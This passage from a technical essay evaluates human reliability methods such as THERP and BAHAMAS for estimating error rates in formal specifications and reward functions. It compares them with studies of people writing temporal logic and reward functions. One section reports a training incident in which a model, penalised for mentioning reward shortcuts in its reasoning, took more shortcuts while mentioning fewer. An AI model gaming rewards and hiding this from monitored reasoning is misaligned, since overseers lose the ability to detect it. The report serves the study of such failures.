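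Besides the missing alarms and instrument readings, the analogy is weak because the diagnosis table covers a different kind of action from software development. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) divides HRA into actions before a failure, actions that directly cause one, and actions in response to one. It puts software development in the first group, along with maintenance and calibration, but the diagnosis table belongs to the third.

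For the engineer's three tasks, the unit of analysis is a bigger problem than the choice of table. THERP's default is for a single error of omission or commission, but "create technical specifications" covers an entire document. If the document has 100 items and each has an independent 0.6% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is about 45%. Shorthill and colleagues explain that HRA does not examine every keystroke, so an HEP can show only that a task went wrong through some unknown number of faults. This definition is workable, but it requires an error rate for whole documents, which the default does not provide. Treating the robot's specification as one task would give a 0.6% chance of error before review, compared with 4.7% when the analyst counts its eight items.

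### What review and earlier successes contribute

Without reviewers, the same inputs give 12,018 errors per million, or about 1.2%. The assumed review therefore reduces the general result by a factor of about 40 and the specific result by a factor of about 74. If every reviewer had low dependence, the total would fall by a factor of about 226 to 0.0000531, the value Bao and colleagues publish for high-quality development.

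Most of this reduction comes from the dependence weights. Under these weights, a moderately dependent reviewer misses at least one error in 7, and two such reviewers both miss at least one in 49. The case study's reviewers are close to these minimums. The stakeholders, for example, would miss only one error in 10,000 if they were independent, because they are assigned the same HEP as the group they check. THERP has a separate table for checkers, and using its usual value of 0.1 would raise the general total from 304 to 687 per million.

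Bao and colleagues give two examples of how to choose the level of dependence. In the first, a manager checks a new employee's work closely because they don't yet trust the employee. In the second, a manager trusts an employee completely but checks closely because the task is critical. Dependence is low in both cases. Both examples are plausible, but one could as easily argue that complete trust leads to a cursory review. The choice has a considerable effect on the result, since moving a single reviewer from moderate to low dependence cuts the estimated remaining errors by a factor of more than two and a half.

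The stakeholders are a sensible choice to review the scope and purpose. They correspond to the building manager, the only person who can say that the robot should not stop at the address early. But in the general case, stakeholder review removes a smaller share of errors than review by two of the engineer's colleagues, because the stakeholders count as one reviewer, while the two colleagues' probabilities of missing an error are multiplied together.

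Dependence between tasks lowers the estimate as well. Under high dependence, success on one task halves the HEP of the next, while failure raises it to slightly over 50%. Suppose two tasks each have an HEP of 0.01. The overall error rate on the second is then:

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 0.01

The error rate stays the same, but the errors now tend to occur together, so fewer projects contain any. This is a reasonable model of two tasks that depend on the same understanding.

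THERP's dependence adjustment works badly when tasks have very different human error probabilities (HEPs). Identifying the right codes and standards has a nominal HEP of 0.0001, so this step almost always succeeds. The next step, the testing plan, has an HEP of 0.005991 and high dependence. Because the adjustment lowers the HEP after a success and raises it only after a failure, which is rare here, the error rate for the plan falls to about half. Choosing the right codes and standards doesn't explain why an engineer would make half as many errors in a testing plan. Without any dependence between tasks, the general total would be 465 per million instead of 304.

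### Why a common error in the probabilities cancels

In the early version of BAHAMAS, such doubtful inputs have little effect on the estimate of how often the processor fails, because the method starts from a failure probability for similar software and uses THERP only to adjust it.

The starting value rests on operating records that the NRC's earlier study had collected. Safety software had responded to 4,457 demands without a failure. Shorthill and colleagues combined these records with a prior, a distribution for the failure probability before seeing the data, and obtained a mean of 0.000204 per demand. They then used the network to calculate the probability that typical software contains faults, 0.01285. Dividing the first number by the second gives what they call the fault parameter:

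0.000204 / 0.01285 ≈ 0.0159

In effect, software with faults in it fails on about 1.6% of demands. The same network gives 0.01179 for the specific system, and multiplying by the fault parameter gives its failure probability. Written out in full, the calculation is:

0.000204 × (0.01179 / 0.01285) ≈ 0.000187

The THERP values appear only in the ratio, so scaling them all together barely changes the result. If the HEPs for requirements and for software development were all ten times higher, both fault probabilities would rise almost tenfold and the result would be 0.000188. The 2020 report also arrives at 0.000187, although its fault probabilities are different (0.0103 and 0.00943), apparently because it counts four components of the processor and the later paper counts five.

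This explains why Bao and colleagues expect consistent results whichever HRA method the analyst chooses, but insist on using the same method for the general and specific cases because different methods produce different values. A method's scale cancels out only if the method is used for both cases.

An error cancels only if it affects both cases in the same proportion. In the comparison of six methods, replacing an experienced author with a newcomer multiplied the SPAR-H estimate by 25 but raised the INTENT estimate by only a quarter. If the general case were the experienced author and the specific case the newcomer, the two methods would give very different ratios and therefore very different failure probabilities. The case study avoids this problem because its two cases are nearly identical.

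The human reliability analysis changes the starting value by only 8%, and all of that change comes from assuming that some reviewers are less dependent than usual. The choice of prior matters more. The Jeffreys prior, which is commonly used when a record contains no failures, gives a mean of about 0.00011 instead of 0.000204 and nearly halves the final result.

Shorthill and colleagues note that their results fall within the strictest safety level of the international standard IEC 61508, which allows at most 0.0001 failures per demand. This offers little support for the method, because they had used that level to choose the peak of their prior. The probability that a single processor fails alone is 0.000177, which is above the limit.

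Only the probability that all the processors fail together, 0.0000093, meets it. The team calculated this figure by assuming that 5% of failures have a common cause. That looks low for errors in requirements. If identical processors run the same software, they all share any wrong requirement, and one would fail alone only if its inputs or timing differed from the others'.

For the robot, the ratio would be more useful than the absolute HEPs, but an analyst would also need the starting value. No one has counted the failures in thousands of specifications comparable to the building manager's request, so the analyst would have no such record to estimate that value from.

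### How the current version differs

The current version of BAHAMAS no longer scales its result to an operating record. It assesses development in six stages, treats the tasks as independent, and now models review in its Bayesian network instead of with THERP.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction*, part of the method's online documentation, acknowledges that THERP offers no guidance on creating technical documents or code. The laboratory extends THERP by assuming that every development error is a diagnosis error, an omission, a commission or a combination of these. The median error probabilities are still 0.0001 for general diagnosis and 0.003 each for omission and commission. A lower diagnosis value of 0.00001 applies to simple, well-understood tasks. In 2021, Shorthill and colleagues had already called THERP an ageing method and suggested that another might suit software development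 better.

The documentation now gives the values as distributions. The diagnosis values have an error factor of 30, so general diagnosis, with a median of 0.0001, has a 90% range from about 0.000003 to 0.003. Its mean is about 0.00085, more than eight times the median. A project manager who saw only the median in a summary would get far too favourable an impression.

#### Credit for what reviewers look for

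The current version also accounts for what reviewers examined. It uses orthogonal defect classification, an IBM scheme that sorts software defects into types and lists triggers, the aspects of a review or test that reveal defects. For a design review, these include logic flow, side effects and rare situations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* defines trigger coverage, TC, as the average share of relevant triggers that reviewers covered, and R as the average number of reviews per task.

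Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* combines them as follows:

P(defect of a given type remains) = P(human error in the stage) × G × exp(−4 × TC × R)

G is the general probability of that type of defect in that stage. The exponential is the fraction of such defects that survives review. The table compares it with the earlier treatment, using the lowest miss rates possible under moderate dependence.

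| Reviews per task | Half the triggers covered | All triggers covered | Earlier version, moderate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 2.0%, with no credit for a third reviewer |

One or two reviews get about as much credit as before when half the triggers are covered, and far more when all of them are. The credit also has no limit, because each additional review counts as removing the same fraction of the remaining defects, as if the reviewers were independent. Three colleagues who all think "eventually" means "soon" would therefore get the same credit as three who learned temporal logic separately.

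Trigger coverage (TC) is still a better guide to a specification review than the SPAR-H questions about crew, time and place. A reviewer of the robot's formula who considers rare situations might think of a delivery before the collection, which a reviewer who checks only that each sentence of the request has a clause would probably miss. But the calculation averages coverage over all the triggers, so checking one aspect thoroughly raises the estimated removal rate for every type of defect. If four triggers are relevant and the reviewer skips only rare situations, TC is 0.75 and the estimated removal rate is 95%, even though the review may well miss the early-delivery defect.

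#### Every remaining defect causes a failure

The current version calculates the probability of a failure by multiplying the probability of each defect type by the probability that this type leads to the failure, then adding the results. The laboratory points out that this assumes any defect left in the software becomes active (an activation probability of one), and it leaves refinements to future work.

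In the 2021 calculation, by contrast, software with faults failed on only 1.6% of demands. Without that factor, the failure probability would have equaled the fault probability of 0.01179, which is 63 times the published result. The current version has different inputs and review credits, so its results need not be that much higher, but it no longer has an operating record to constrain them. If all the HEPs are ten times too high, the predicted failure probability is now about ten times too high. The problems with the diagnosis analogy and with using one HEP per document, which hardly affected the earlier result, now fully affect the current one.

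An activation probability of one would also be wrong for many errors in the robot's specification. If the robot's usual route avoids the stairwell, counting F ¬s (be outside the stairwell at some point) as a failure on every trip would exaggerate the risk. An analyst who wants to know only whether the specification matches the intention can ignore activation and stop at the probability that a defect remains.

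### Whether a software fault can have a probability

BAHAMAS assigns a probability to software failure, which looks deterministic. A program with a wrong requirement fails every time under certain combinations of inputs and internal state, and never under others. It has no element of chance comparable to that of a worn valve, which may or may not stick on a given day.

In the 2022 report, Bao and colleagues define a fault as a defect that may cause a failure under certain conditions. Those conditions can occur at random even though the program's response to them is fixed, so a failure caused by a systematic fault can still have a probability. Suppose the robot trained on F ¬s enters the stairwell whenever the corridor is blocked and never otherwise. If people block the corridor with boxes at random on 2% of days, the robot has a 2% chance of failing on any given day.

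The probability therefore depends on the building as well as the software. The same robot never fails in a building where nobody leaves boxes in the corridor. Likewise, the 4,457 successful demands are informative about a new reactor only if its software is of similar quality and faces similar conditions. The current calculation does not include random triggering conditions and treats every remaining defect as active.

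With a learning agent, the conditions may not be random either, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well. If delivering before collecting allows a shorter route, the robot may deliver first on every trip that passes the address. The activation probability then depends on how much the error raises the agent's score, which a record of random demands on reactor software does not measure.

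In BAHAMAS, this difficulty arises after the human error probability (HEP) is estimated, in the step from a person's error to a machine's failure. It does not affect the HEP itself, because which author does the job and how well the work goes that day both vary by chance.

### Peer review and validation

BAHAMAS is part of a framework that the laboratory set out in its 2022 report. The framework also includes a hazard analysis and a separate method for software with plenty of test data. Reviewers from the NRC, EPRI, the reactor supplier GE Hitachi and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute examined the framework, and the laboratory delivered a report on their comments in March 2023.

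In its slides on the year's work, Idaho National Laboratory calls the feedback positive and reports that the framework meets a need in the industry and closes gaps in current practice. It also mentions suggestions for developing the method further and combining it with EPRI's tools. The framework could meet a need and still give wrong numbers, since an industry without an accepted method will welcome a usable one.

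The 2022 report states that its analyses demonstrate the framework and do not evaluate actual systems, and that they use very limited design information and test data. The 2023 follow-up, Idaho National Laboratory's *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, also presents its analyses as demonstrations.

In 2021, Shorthill and colleagues wrote that one central assumption still needed validation, namely that an analyst can predict a system's reliability by comparing the quality of its development with that of similar systems. The laboratory's 2024 report, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues), fully explains the theory behind BAHAMAS and includes a user guide, but lists no validation study. It describes collaborations with industry and a plan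 to turn the methods into software, and repeats that the results come from limited design and testing information.

Data for a partial test may now exist. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* draws on the operating history of digital systems in nuclear plants, which an analyst could compare with predicted failure probabilities. A match would not show that the HEPs were right, because an HEP that is too high and a review credit that is too generous can offset each other. To test the 0.006 for "create technical specifications", someone would have to collect completed specifications before any review and count how many contain errors.

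## Error rates measured when people write formal specifications

The closest available evidence to a count of errors in unreviewed specifications comes from studies in which people do short tasks with known answers. In some studies, participants write a formula or a reward function, which tests a specification author's error probability. In others, they read or judge a formula that someone else wrote, which is more informative about a reviewer's error probability.

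### Writing temporal logic formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) surveyed students and researchers over two years. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, using software that steered them towards questions that produced disagreement. Three further groups then answered the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions. In a typical question, participants write a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula that requires a red light to come on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first.

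A participant's answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The question included the propositions and the English sentence, so the error rates cover only mistakes in writing clauses.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added five sets of answers. Three came from people who already knew LTL, and covered both LTL and a variant for traces that end. The other two came from students in an embedded systems course, who answered one set of questions after reading a textbook chapter and a harder set after a lecture.

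| Group | People | Formulas written | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing one in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: logic students | 57 | 285 | 47% | 23% |
| First study: researchers who had used or met LTL | 29 | 58 | 28% | 15% |
| First study: logic students thinking aloud | 11 | 55 | 47% | 24% |
| Later study: students of planning, 2023 | 22 | 180 | 21% | 16% |
| Later study: students of planning, 2024 | 18 | 180 | 25% | 16% |
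| Later study: symposium on temporal logic for AI | 24 | 95 | 34% | 20% |
| Later study: embedded systems students, before the lecture | 31 | 62 | 66% | 48% |
| Later study: embedded systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 120 | 63% | 39% |

Every group made more errors when writing formulas than when describing them. The samples are small. With 58 answers, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 18% to 40% for the researchers' true error rate on these questions.

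The most common error in the first study was a missing "always", which affected 47 of the 285 formulas from the largest group. In the robot's specification, the same error would turn G(b → F c) into b → F c, which requires recharging only if the battery is low at the first step. A robot that starts fully charged would satisfy the clause without ever visiting the charger.

Some participants made an error closely resembling the robot's early delivery when specifying a light that comes on exactly once. They wrote F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which means that at some point the light is on and then stays off. This doesn't restrict earlier steps, so the light may already have come on any number of times. The robot formula F(p ∧ F d) also leaves earlier steps unrestricted. Twelve of the 57 logic students (21%) made this kind of error. In the later study, 14 people made it in 24 formulas for the same light, because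 those who made it in one logic usually repeated it in the other.

Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. In the largest group, 18 of the formulas marked wrong fitted a different reading of the English, such as taking "will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first. Counting these as correct would lower the group's error rate from 47% to about 41%. A building manager's request would probably be more ambiguous than the survey's sentences, but someone writing a specification at work could ask the manager what the request meant.

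### Writing reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied people who could test the reward functions they wrote. Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The goal was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

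The researchers checked each function by calculating the best policy under it and comparing that policy's performance with the best possible. A function therefore was not counted as a failure just because an agent had trained too briefly. Of the 30 final reward functions, 16 (53%) failed for at least one placement of food and water.

A simple reward function, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, matches the stated goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants tried to help the agent with extra rewards or penalties. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both, but the best policy under that function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

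This participant understood each number but not how the numbers would add up over 200 steps. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. In Reason's terms, these errors are mistakes rather than slips, and proofreading the four numbers would not reveal them.

The study's working method was realistic. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications and reports that all eight author teams who described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward function and the related settings, so anyone counting reward errors in published research would first have to ask the authors for the missing details.

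### Reading and judging formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a task similar to a reviewer's. They saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether it allowed blue to lose.

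Participants each judged 30 cases and were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

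This result is not a direct measure of a reviewer's miss rate. A participant who answered "no plan can satisfy it" about a specification that allowed a loss scored zero, but in a real review would have rejected the specification. Most participants were also new to the notation. Still, their tendency to approve specifications is a reason for caution in applying THERP's miss rate of 0.1 to a reviewer of formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they have found one winning plan. A reviewer would make the same mistake by approving the robot's formula after imagining a robot that collects the parcel, delivers it and recharges.

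#### Predicting errors from features of a formula

Long before these studies, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tried to predict errors much as a reliability analyst would. They tested 120 people who knew Z, a notation that describes software with logic and set theory. In the experiment on "if … then" rules, participants chose the conclusion that followed from a short specification. They were right 79% of the time when the specification was about colours and shapes, and 90% when it was about realistic applications such as a library database.

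From these answers, the researchers fitted a logistic model. It adds up a score z from the reader's expertise, the type of inference and the type of material, and converts it to a probability of being right:

p = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))

A change in z multiplies the odds of an error, much as SPAR-H's correction for several adverse factors does. Being a novice instead of an expert lowers z by 1.78, which multiplies the odds of an error by about 5.9. Abstract material multiplies them by 2.4. Both multipliers are performance shaping factors derived from counted errors, which is rare among the methods compared so far.

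The model also estimates how the form of a rule affects errors. Suppose a specification says, "If the missile is not at its target, the report is a miss." An expert who knows that the report is a hit has a 4.4% chance of failing to conclude that the missile is at its target. Rewriting the rule as "If the report is a hit, the missile is at its target" lowers that chance to 0.5%. Both versions lead to the same conclusion, but the second only requires the expert to reason forward from the "if" part.

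The model's predictive power is modest, explaining 18% of the variability in the answers. It classifies 88% of them correctly, but about 85% of the answers were right, so predicting "right" every time would do nearly as well. It also covers only single rules without nesting or temporal operators, so it gives no estimate for a clause such as G(b → F c).

In an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer reviewers may miss such errors because the reviewers are likely to make them too.

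#### Judging traces instead of formulas

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for people to choose among several candidate formulas for an English sentence without reading the formulas. Software finds traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and a person decides whether each trace fits the sentence. Participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such decisions, depending on the number of candidates. These figures measure effort rather than accuracy, so they cannot yet replace a miss rate. The procedure is similar to showing the building manager a trace with an early delivery, and it works only if at least one candidate formula is right.

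### The estimates beside the measurements

A survey answer is one formula for one sentence, roughly equivalent to one of the robot's three clauses. It counts as one item in THERP, with an HEP of 0.6%. The estimates from HEART, SPAR-H and the other methods do not depend on the length of the specification, so they also apply to a single formula if the analyst keeps the same ratings. A reward function is a whole specification, which would count as four items in THERP, with an HEP of 2.4%, and as one document in BAHAMAS, with an HEP of 0.6%.

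The table compares the estimates for the experienced author with the error rates measured for the researchers in the first LTL study and for the reward designers, although seven of those designers were undergraduates. It compares the estimates for the newcomer with the rates for the embedded systems students after their lecture, who answered nearly the same questions as the researchers. All estimates are for unreviewed work. Each factor is the measured rate divided by the estimate, or the estimate divided by the measured rate where the estimate is too high.

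| Method | Experienced author, estimate | Against researchers' formulas (28% wrong) | Against reward functions (53% wrong) | Newcomer, estimate | Against students' formulas (63% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.6%, or 2.4% for a reward function | 47 times too low | 22 times too low | 1.2% | 53 times too low |
| BAHAMAS | 0.6% | 47 times too low | 89 times too low | – | – |
| HEART | 32% | 1.1 times too high | 1.7 times too low | 72% to 100% | 1.1 to 1.6 times too high |
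| SPAR-H | 2% | 14 times too low | 27 times too low | 50% | 1.3 times too low |
| INTENT | 2% | 14 times too low | 27 times too low | 2.6% | 24 times too low |
| CREAM, lower category | 2% | 14 times too low | 27 times too low | 29% | 2.2 times too low |
| CREAM, higher category | 21% | 1.3 times too low | 2.5 times too low | 100% | 1.6 times too high |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 6.7% | 4.2 times too low | 8 times too low | 40% | 1.6 times too low |

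Nearly every estimate is too low for the experienced author. HEART comes closest, but its estimate ignores the specification's length, so it might not be close for a longer one. Several methods are more accurate for the newcomer, partly because their estimates are already near the top of the scale and so cannot be too low by a large factor.

The researchers' error rate is also far above the uncertainty range for THERP's 0.6% estimate. Even with the omission and commission values both at their upper bounds of 0.015, the HEP per item is about 3%, and the researchers' rate is more than nine times higher.

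Estimating the error rate for a whole specification from the survey results requires an assumption about how errors cluster. If an experienced author gets each of the robot's three clauses wrong with probability 0.28, independently, the chance of at least one wrong clause is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. If the same 28% of authors get all three clauses wrong, the chance is 28%. THERP's estimate for three clauses without the definitions is 1.8%, which is 16 to 35 times too low.

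### Why the measured rates are so high

Inexperience explains only a small part of the gap, because THERP's estimate is 47 times too low even for the researchers, who are the experienced group. On nearly the same questions, the embedded systems students were wrong 2.3 times as often as the researchers, an odds ratio of about 4.5. This ratio is not far from the factor of 5.9 for novices reading Z, and it lies between the multiplier of 3 that HEART and IDHEAS-ECA use for inexperience and the 10 in SPAR-H.

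Good teaching may matter as much as experience. The planning students of 2023 also took the first study's LTL survey as homework and got 92% of the answers right across all question types. Only 5 of the 19 questions ask for a formula, so even if every wrong answer was to one of these, the error rate for writing formulas was at most about 30%. If writing was as hard as the other tasks, the error rate was 8%, which is still 13 times THERP's value.

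Low stakes could also have raised the error rates. The logic students received full credit for any honest attempt, and 10 of the 24 symposium participants finished their survey within the allotted 15 minutes. But Booth and colleagues offered a bonus for the best agents and gave people an hour, and more than half of the reward functions were still wrong.

#### Tools

The survey didn't provide participants with software to show which traces their formula allowed, although some may have used it anyway. A tool would have to reveal 98% of the errors to bring the researchers' error rate from 28% down to 0.6%. The reward designers could test their functions by training agents and watching the results, but their experience suggests that such testing misses some errors. Of the final functions, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47% when they were in opposite ones, so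 a participant whose agents happened to train in easy layouts had no reason to suspect a problem.

Greenman and colleagues note that a system and its formula may be wrong in the same way, in which case a model checker finds no conflict between them.

#### Review

A lack of review cannot explain the gap, because the estimates in the table also assume that nobody checks the result. Review could reduce the errors that reach training, but the surveys give reason to expect strong dependence between the errors of people with the same background.

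One misconception is that x U y (x until y) can hold even if y never happens, as long as x continues. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud showed it. If one of those nine writes a specification and a random classmate reviews it, the chance that the reviewer shares the misconception is 8 in 10. If reviewers who share it always miss the resulting errors and other reviewers miss 10% of them, the overall miss rate would be 82%, which is more than THERP's equation gives for high dependence. Only two of the 29 researchers showed the misconception, so the chance that a reviewer shares it with the writer is 1 in 28. That is close to low dependence, but each researcher answered only some of the questions, so the true share with the misconception may be higher.

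The groups are tiny, and the students all had the same teacher. But the calculation uses counts of actual beliefs, which neither the SPAR-H worksheet nor reactor data can supply.

#### Hard questions

The most serious objection to the comparison is how the questions were chosen. The first study selected questions because people got them wrong, and the later study reused many of them. A working specification also contains clauses such as G ¬s, which an experienced author will rarely get wrong.

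Nobody knows what share of clauses in real specifications is as hard as the survey questions. If the share is one in three, as it arguably is for the robot, and the other clauses are always right, the researchers' error rate falls to about 9% per clause, or 16 times THERP's value. If the share is one in ten, the error rate falls to 2.8%. If a tool then reveals four in five of those errors, about 0.6% remains, which is THERP's estimate.

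So two assumptions that are not absurd can close the gap completely. The surveys do not refute THERP as an average over routine clauses, but they do refute it for clauses about order, repetition and "exactly once", which are also the clauses people are most likely to choose temporal logic to express.

#### Slips and misconceptions

THERP's table for written procedures excludes misunderstandings, and the types of error in the first study allow a rough check of its estimate for the remaining errors. Of the 285 formulas from the largest group, two (0.7%) were correct except for missing parentheses, and another nine used a wrong connective or proposition. If all eleven were slips, the rate is 3.9%, which is about six times THERP's estimate but much closer to it than 47% is. The true rate of slips is uncertain, since a person may choose the wrong connective out of confusion, and some missing operators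 may have been slips. Still, THERP may be roughly right about the errors it covers, which would then be a small minority of the errors people make.

### Incidents without a denominator

Real training runs also go wrong because of errors in the objective. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google tried to discourage a model from taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. In the robot's specification, this would resemble a wrong definition more than a wrong clause, because the penalty had a legitimate purpose but covered text it should have left out.

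Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

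These percentages measure the model's behaviour after the error, not how often engineers make such an error. To estimate that rate, an analyst would need the number of opportunities for the error, such as the number of training runs for which someone at Google set up a penalty. The incident is equally compatible with one error in 100 runs, an HEP of 1%, and one in 10,000, an HEP of 0.01%.

The numerator is uncertain too. One known error is a minimum, because others may have gone unnoticed. This kind is easy to overlook, because an engineer who checks the reasoning for shortcuts will find fewer mentions of them as training continues, and may conclude that the penalty is working. Companies also decide which incidents to publish. A longer list of incidents would therefore not give an error rate, and a rise in reports could reflect more errors, more training runs or more disclosure.

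An incident can still show that an error belongs in the task table, much as plant reports helped INTENT's developers compile their list of errors. After reading about the Google case, an analyst should ask which text or data each penalty applies to.

The LTL surveys began with a talk on robot planning that two of the researchers attended. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This showed that people who work with LTL can get it wrong. To find out how often, Greenman and colleagues had to give the same questions to many people and count both the correct and the wrong answers.

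## Where the methods have been tested and where specification writing falls outside

Most of the HRA estimates for specification writing were far below the measured error rates. Either HRA does not work, or it works for reactor operators but not for people who write formulas. Tests on operators and maintenance workers suggest that both explanations are partly right. The methods do fairly well on routine work, but even in control rooms they are inaccurate when the crew has to work something out.

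Swain and Guttmann claimed only that THERP's probabilities would show "relative merits" and serve for "gross comparisons among plants". A fair test of the method therefore checks whether it ranks tasks correctly as well as whether its probabilities are accurate.

### Estimates against known error rates

Barry Kirwan published the best-known test in 1996 and 1997. It covered THERP, HEART and JHEDI (a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry). *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. Kirwan took 30 tasks from a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 of them came from observations in plants or simulators, and the rate for the other came from expert judgement. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the rates from written descriptions.

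On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors* (2024) reports individual scores from 60% to 87%, or 18 to 26 of the 30 tasks.

A factor of ten is a generous margin. If every known rate had been between 0.1% and 10%, an analyst who answered 1% each time would have scored 100%. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts also correlated significantly with the known rates, which identical answers could not have done, so most analysts could tell error-prone tasks from reliable ones. They were much worse at judging their own accuracy. Their judgments overlapped with their actual accuracy by only 23%, and overconfidence was about as common as underconfidence.

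The tasks were mostly maintenance work that people do from skill or by known rules. Kirwan left out knowledge-based tasks. Even so, analysts using THERP had trouble modelling the tasks that involved some thought or diagnosis. The 72% figure therefore provides little evidence about an author who has to work out how to express "deliver only after collecting" in temporal logic.

Kirwan's margin allows a rough comparison between the estimates and the measured error rates for formulas. The researchers in the first LTL survey got 28% of their formulas wrong, so any estimate above 2.8% passes. Only three of the eight estimates for an experienced author pass: HEART's, IDHEAS-ECA's and the higher of CREAM's two. Five of the seven estimates for a newcomer pass, but the measured rate there is 63%, so the margin accepts anything from 6.3% to 100%.

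Bernhard Zimolong's 1992 experiment involved more decision-making. As Boring and colleagues describe it, 48 people ran a simulated factory and had to decide when to stop machines for maintenance. They failed to stop a machine in time on 2.9% of occasions. THERP gave 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, and a method based on expert ratings gave 3.7%. Both methods gave good estimates of the overall rate.

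The experiment also varied the participants' motivation, workload and amount of information across twelve conditions. THERP could not give separate estimates for these conditions because it did not cover the relevant factors. Judges' rankings of the conditions by difficulty correlated only weakly with the results (a rank correlation of 0.38). The judges expected workload to matter most, but motivation and information mattered more. They were not experts, so their rankings are weak evidence about HRA specialists. The experiment does show that an estimate can be right on average and still be little help in choosing what to improve.

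### Predictions for simulator crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested HRA predictions for emergencies, which demand more thought than maintenance. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through accidents in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions without knowing how the crews had performed, and the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions.

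Each crew faced a leak in a steam generator and a loss of the water that feeds the generators, each in an ordinary and a harder version. In the harder version of the leak, the radiation signals that normally reveal it did not work. Half the crews then failed to identify and isolate the leaking generator, whereas crews almost never failed when the signals worked.

The table compares some of the results with estimates from two teams that used ASEP, a shorter version of THERP.

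| Task | Estimated HEP | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The most difficult task in the leak scenarios | 2.5% | all |
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator without radiation signals | 2% | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly, harder leak | 2.5% | 2 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly, ordinary leak | 0.4% | 1 of 14 |
| A task after the loss of feedwater | 31% | none |

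One failure among 14 crews is only weak evidence against an estimated failure rate of 0.4%, since it would happen about one time in 18 if that estimate were correct. Seven failures among 14 would happen about four times in a billion if the true rate were 2%.

For the first four estimates, the teams assumed that crews had nothing left to diagnose once they had opened the right emergency procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked through the steps. For the last estimate, the team included diagnosis and was cautious about how much time the crew would have, and its estimate was too high.

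These are some of the clearest misses, and other teams did better on some tasks. But many methods underestimated the chance of error on the two most difficult tasks in the leak scenarios. The NRC also found that no method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. An analyst who wants a safe upper limit for specification errors therefore can't get one just by choosing a method with a reputation for caution.

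Several newer methods ask the analyst to describe how a failure might unfold. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) had noted that nobody had yet validated such methods empirically. At Halden, the methods' descriptions often matched what crews did, but their probabilities were not necessarily better. An analyst might similarly foresee that an author will take "eventually" to mean "soon" without knowing whether this happens in 2% or 40% of specifications.

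Simulator studies can't test small probabilities. If the true failure rate is 5%, 14 crews will all succeed almost half the time. THERP's default HEP of 0.003 is practically impossible to check this way, because researchers would need about 330 crews on average to see a single failure. But if the true error rate is near 28%, a few dozen people are enough to show that an estimate of 0.6% is wrong.

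### How far analysts agree with one another

With one exception, only one team applied each method at Halden, so the NRC could not separate the method's errors from the team's. An earlier European exercise had already found that results depend heavily on the team. Boring and colleagues describe how 15 teams analysed the same reactor tasks in the late 1980s. At first, the teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then gave every team the same errors to quantify, and many of the probabilities still differed by several orders of magnitude.

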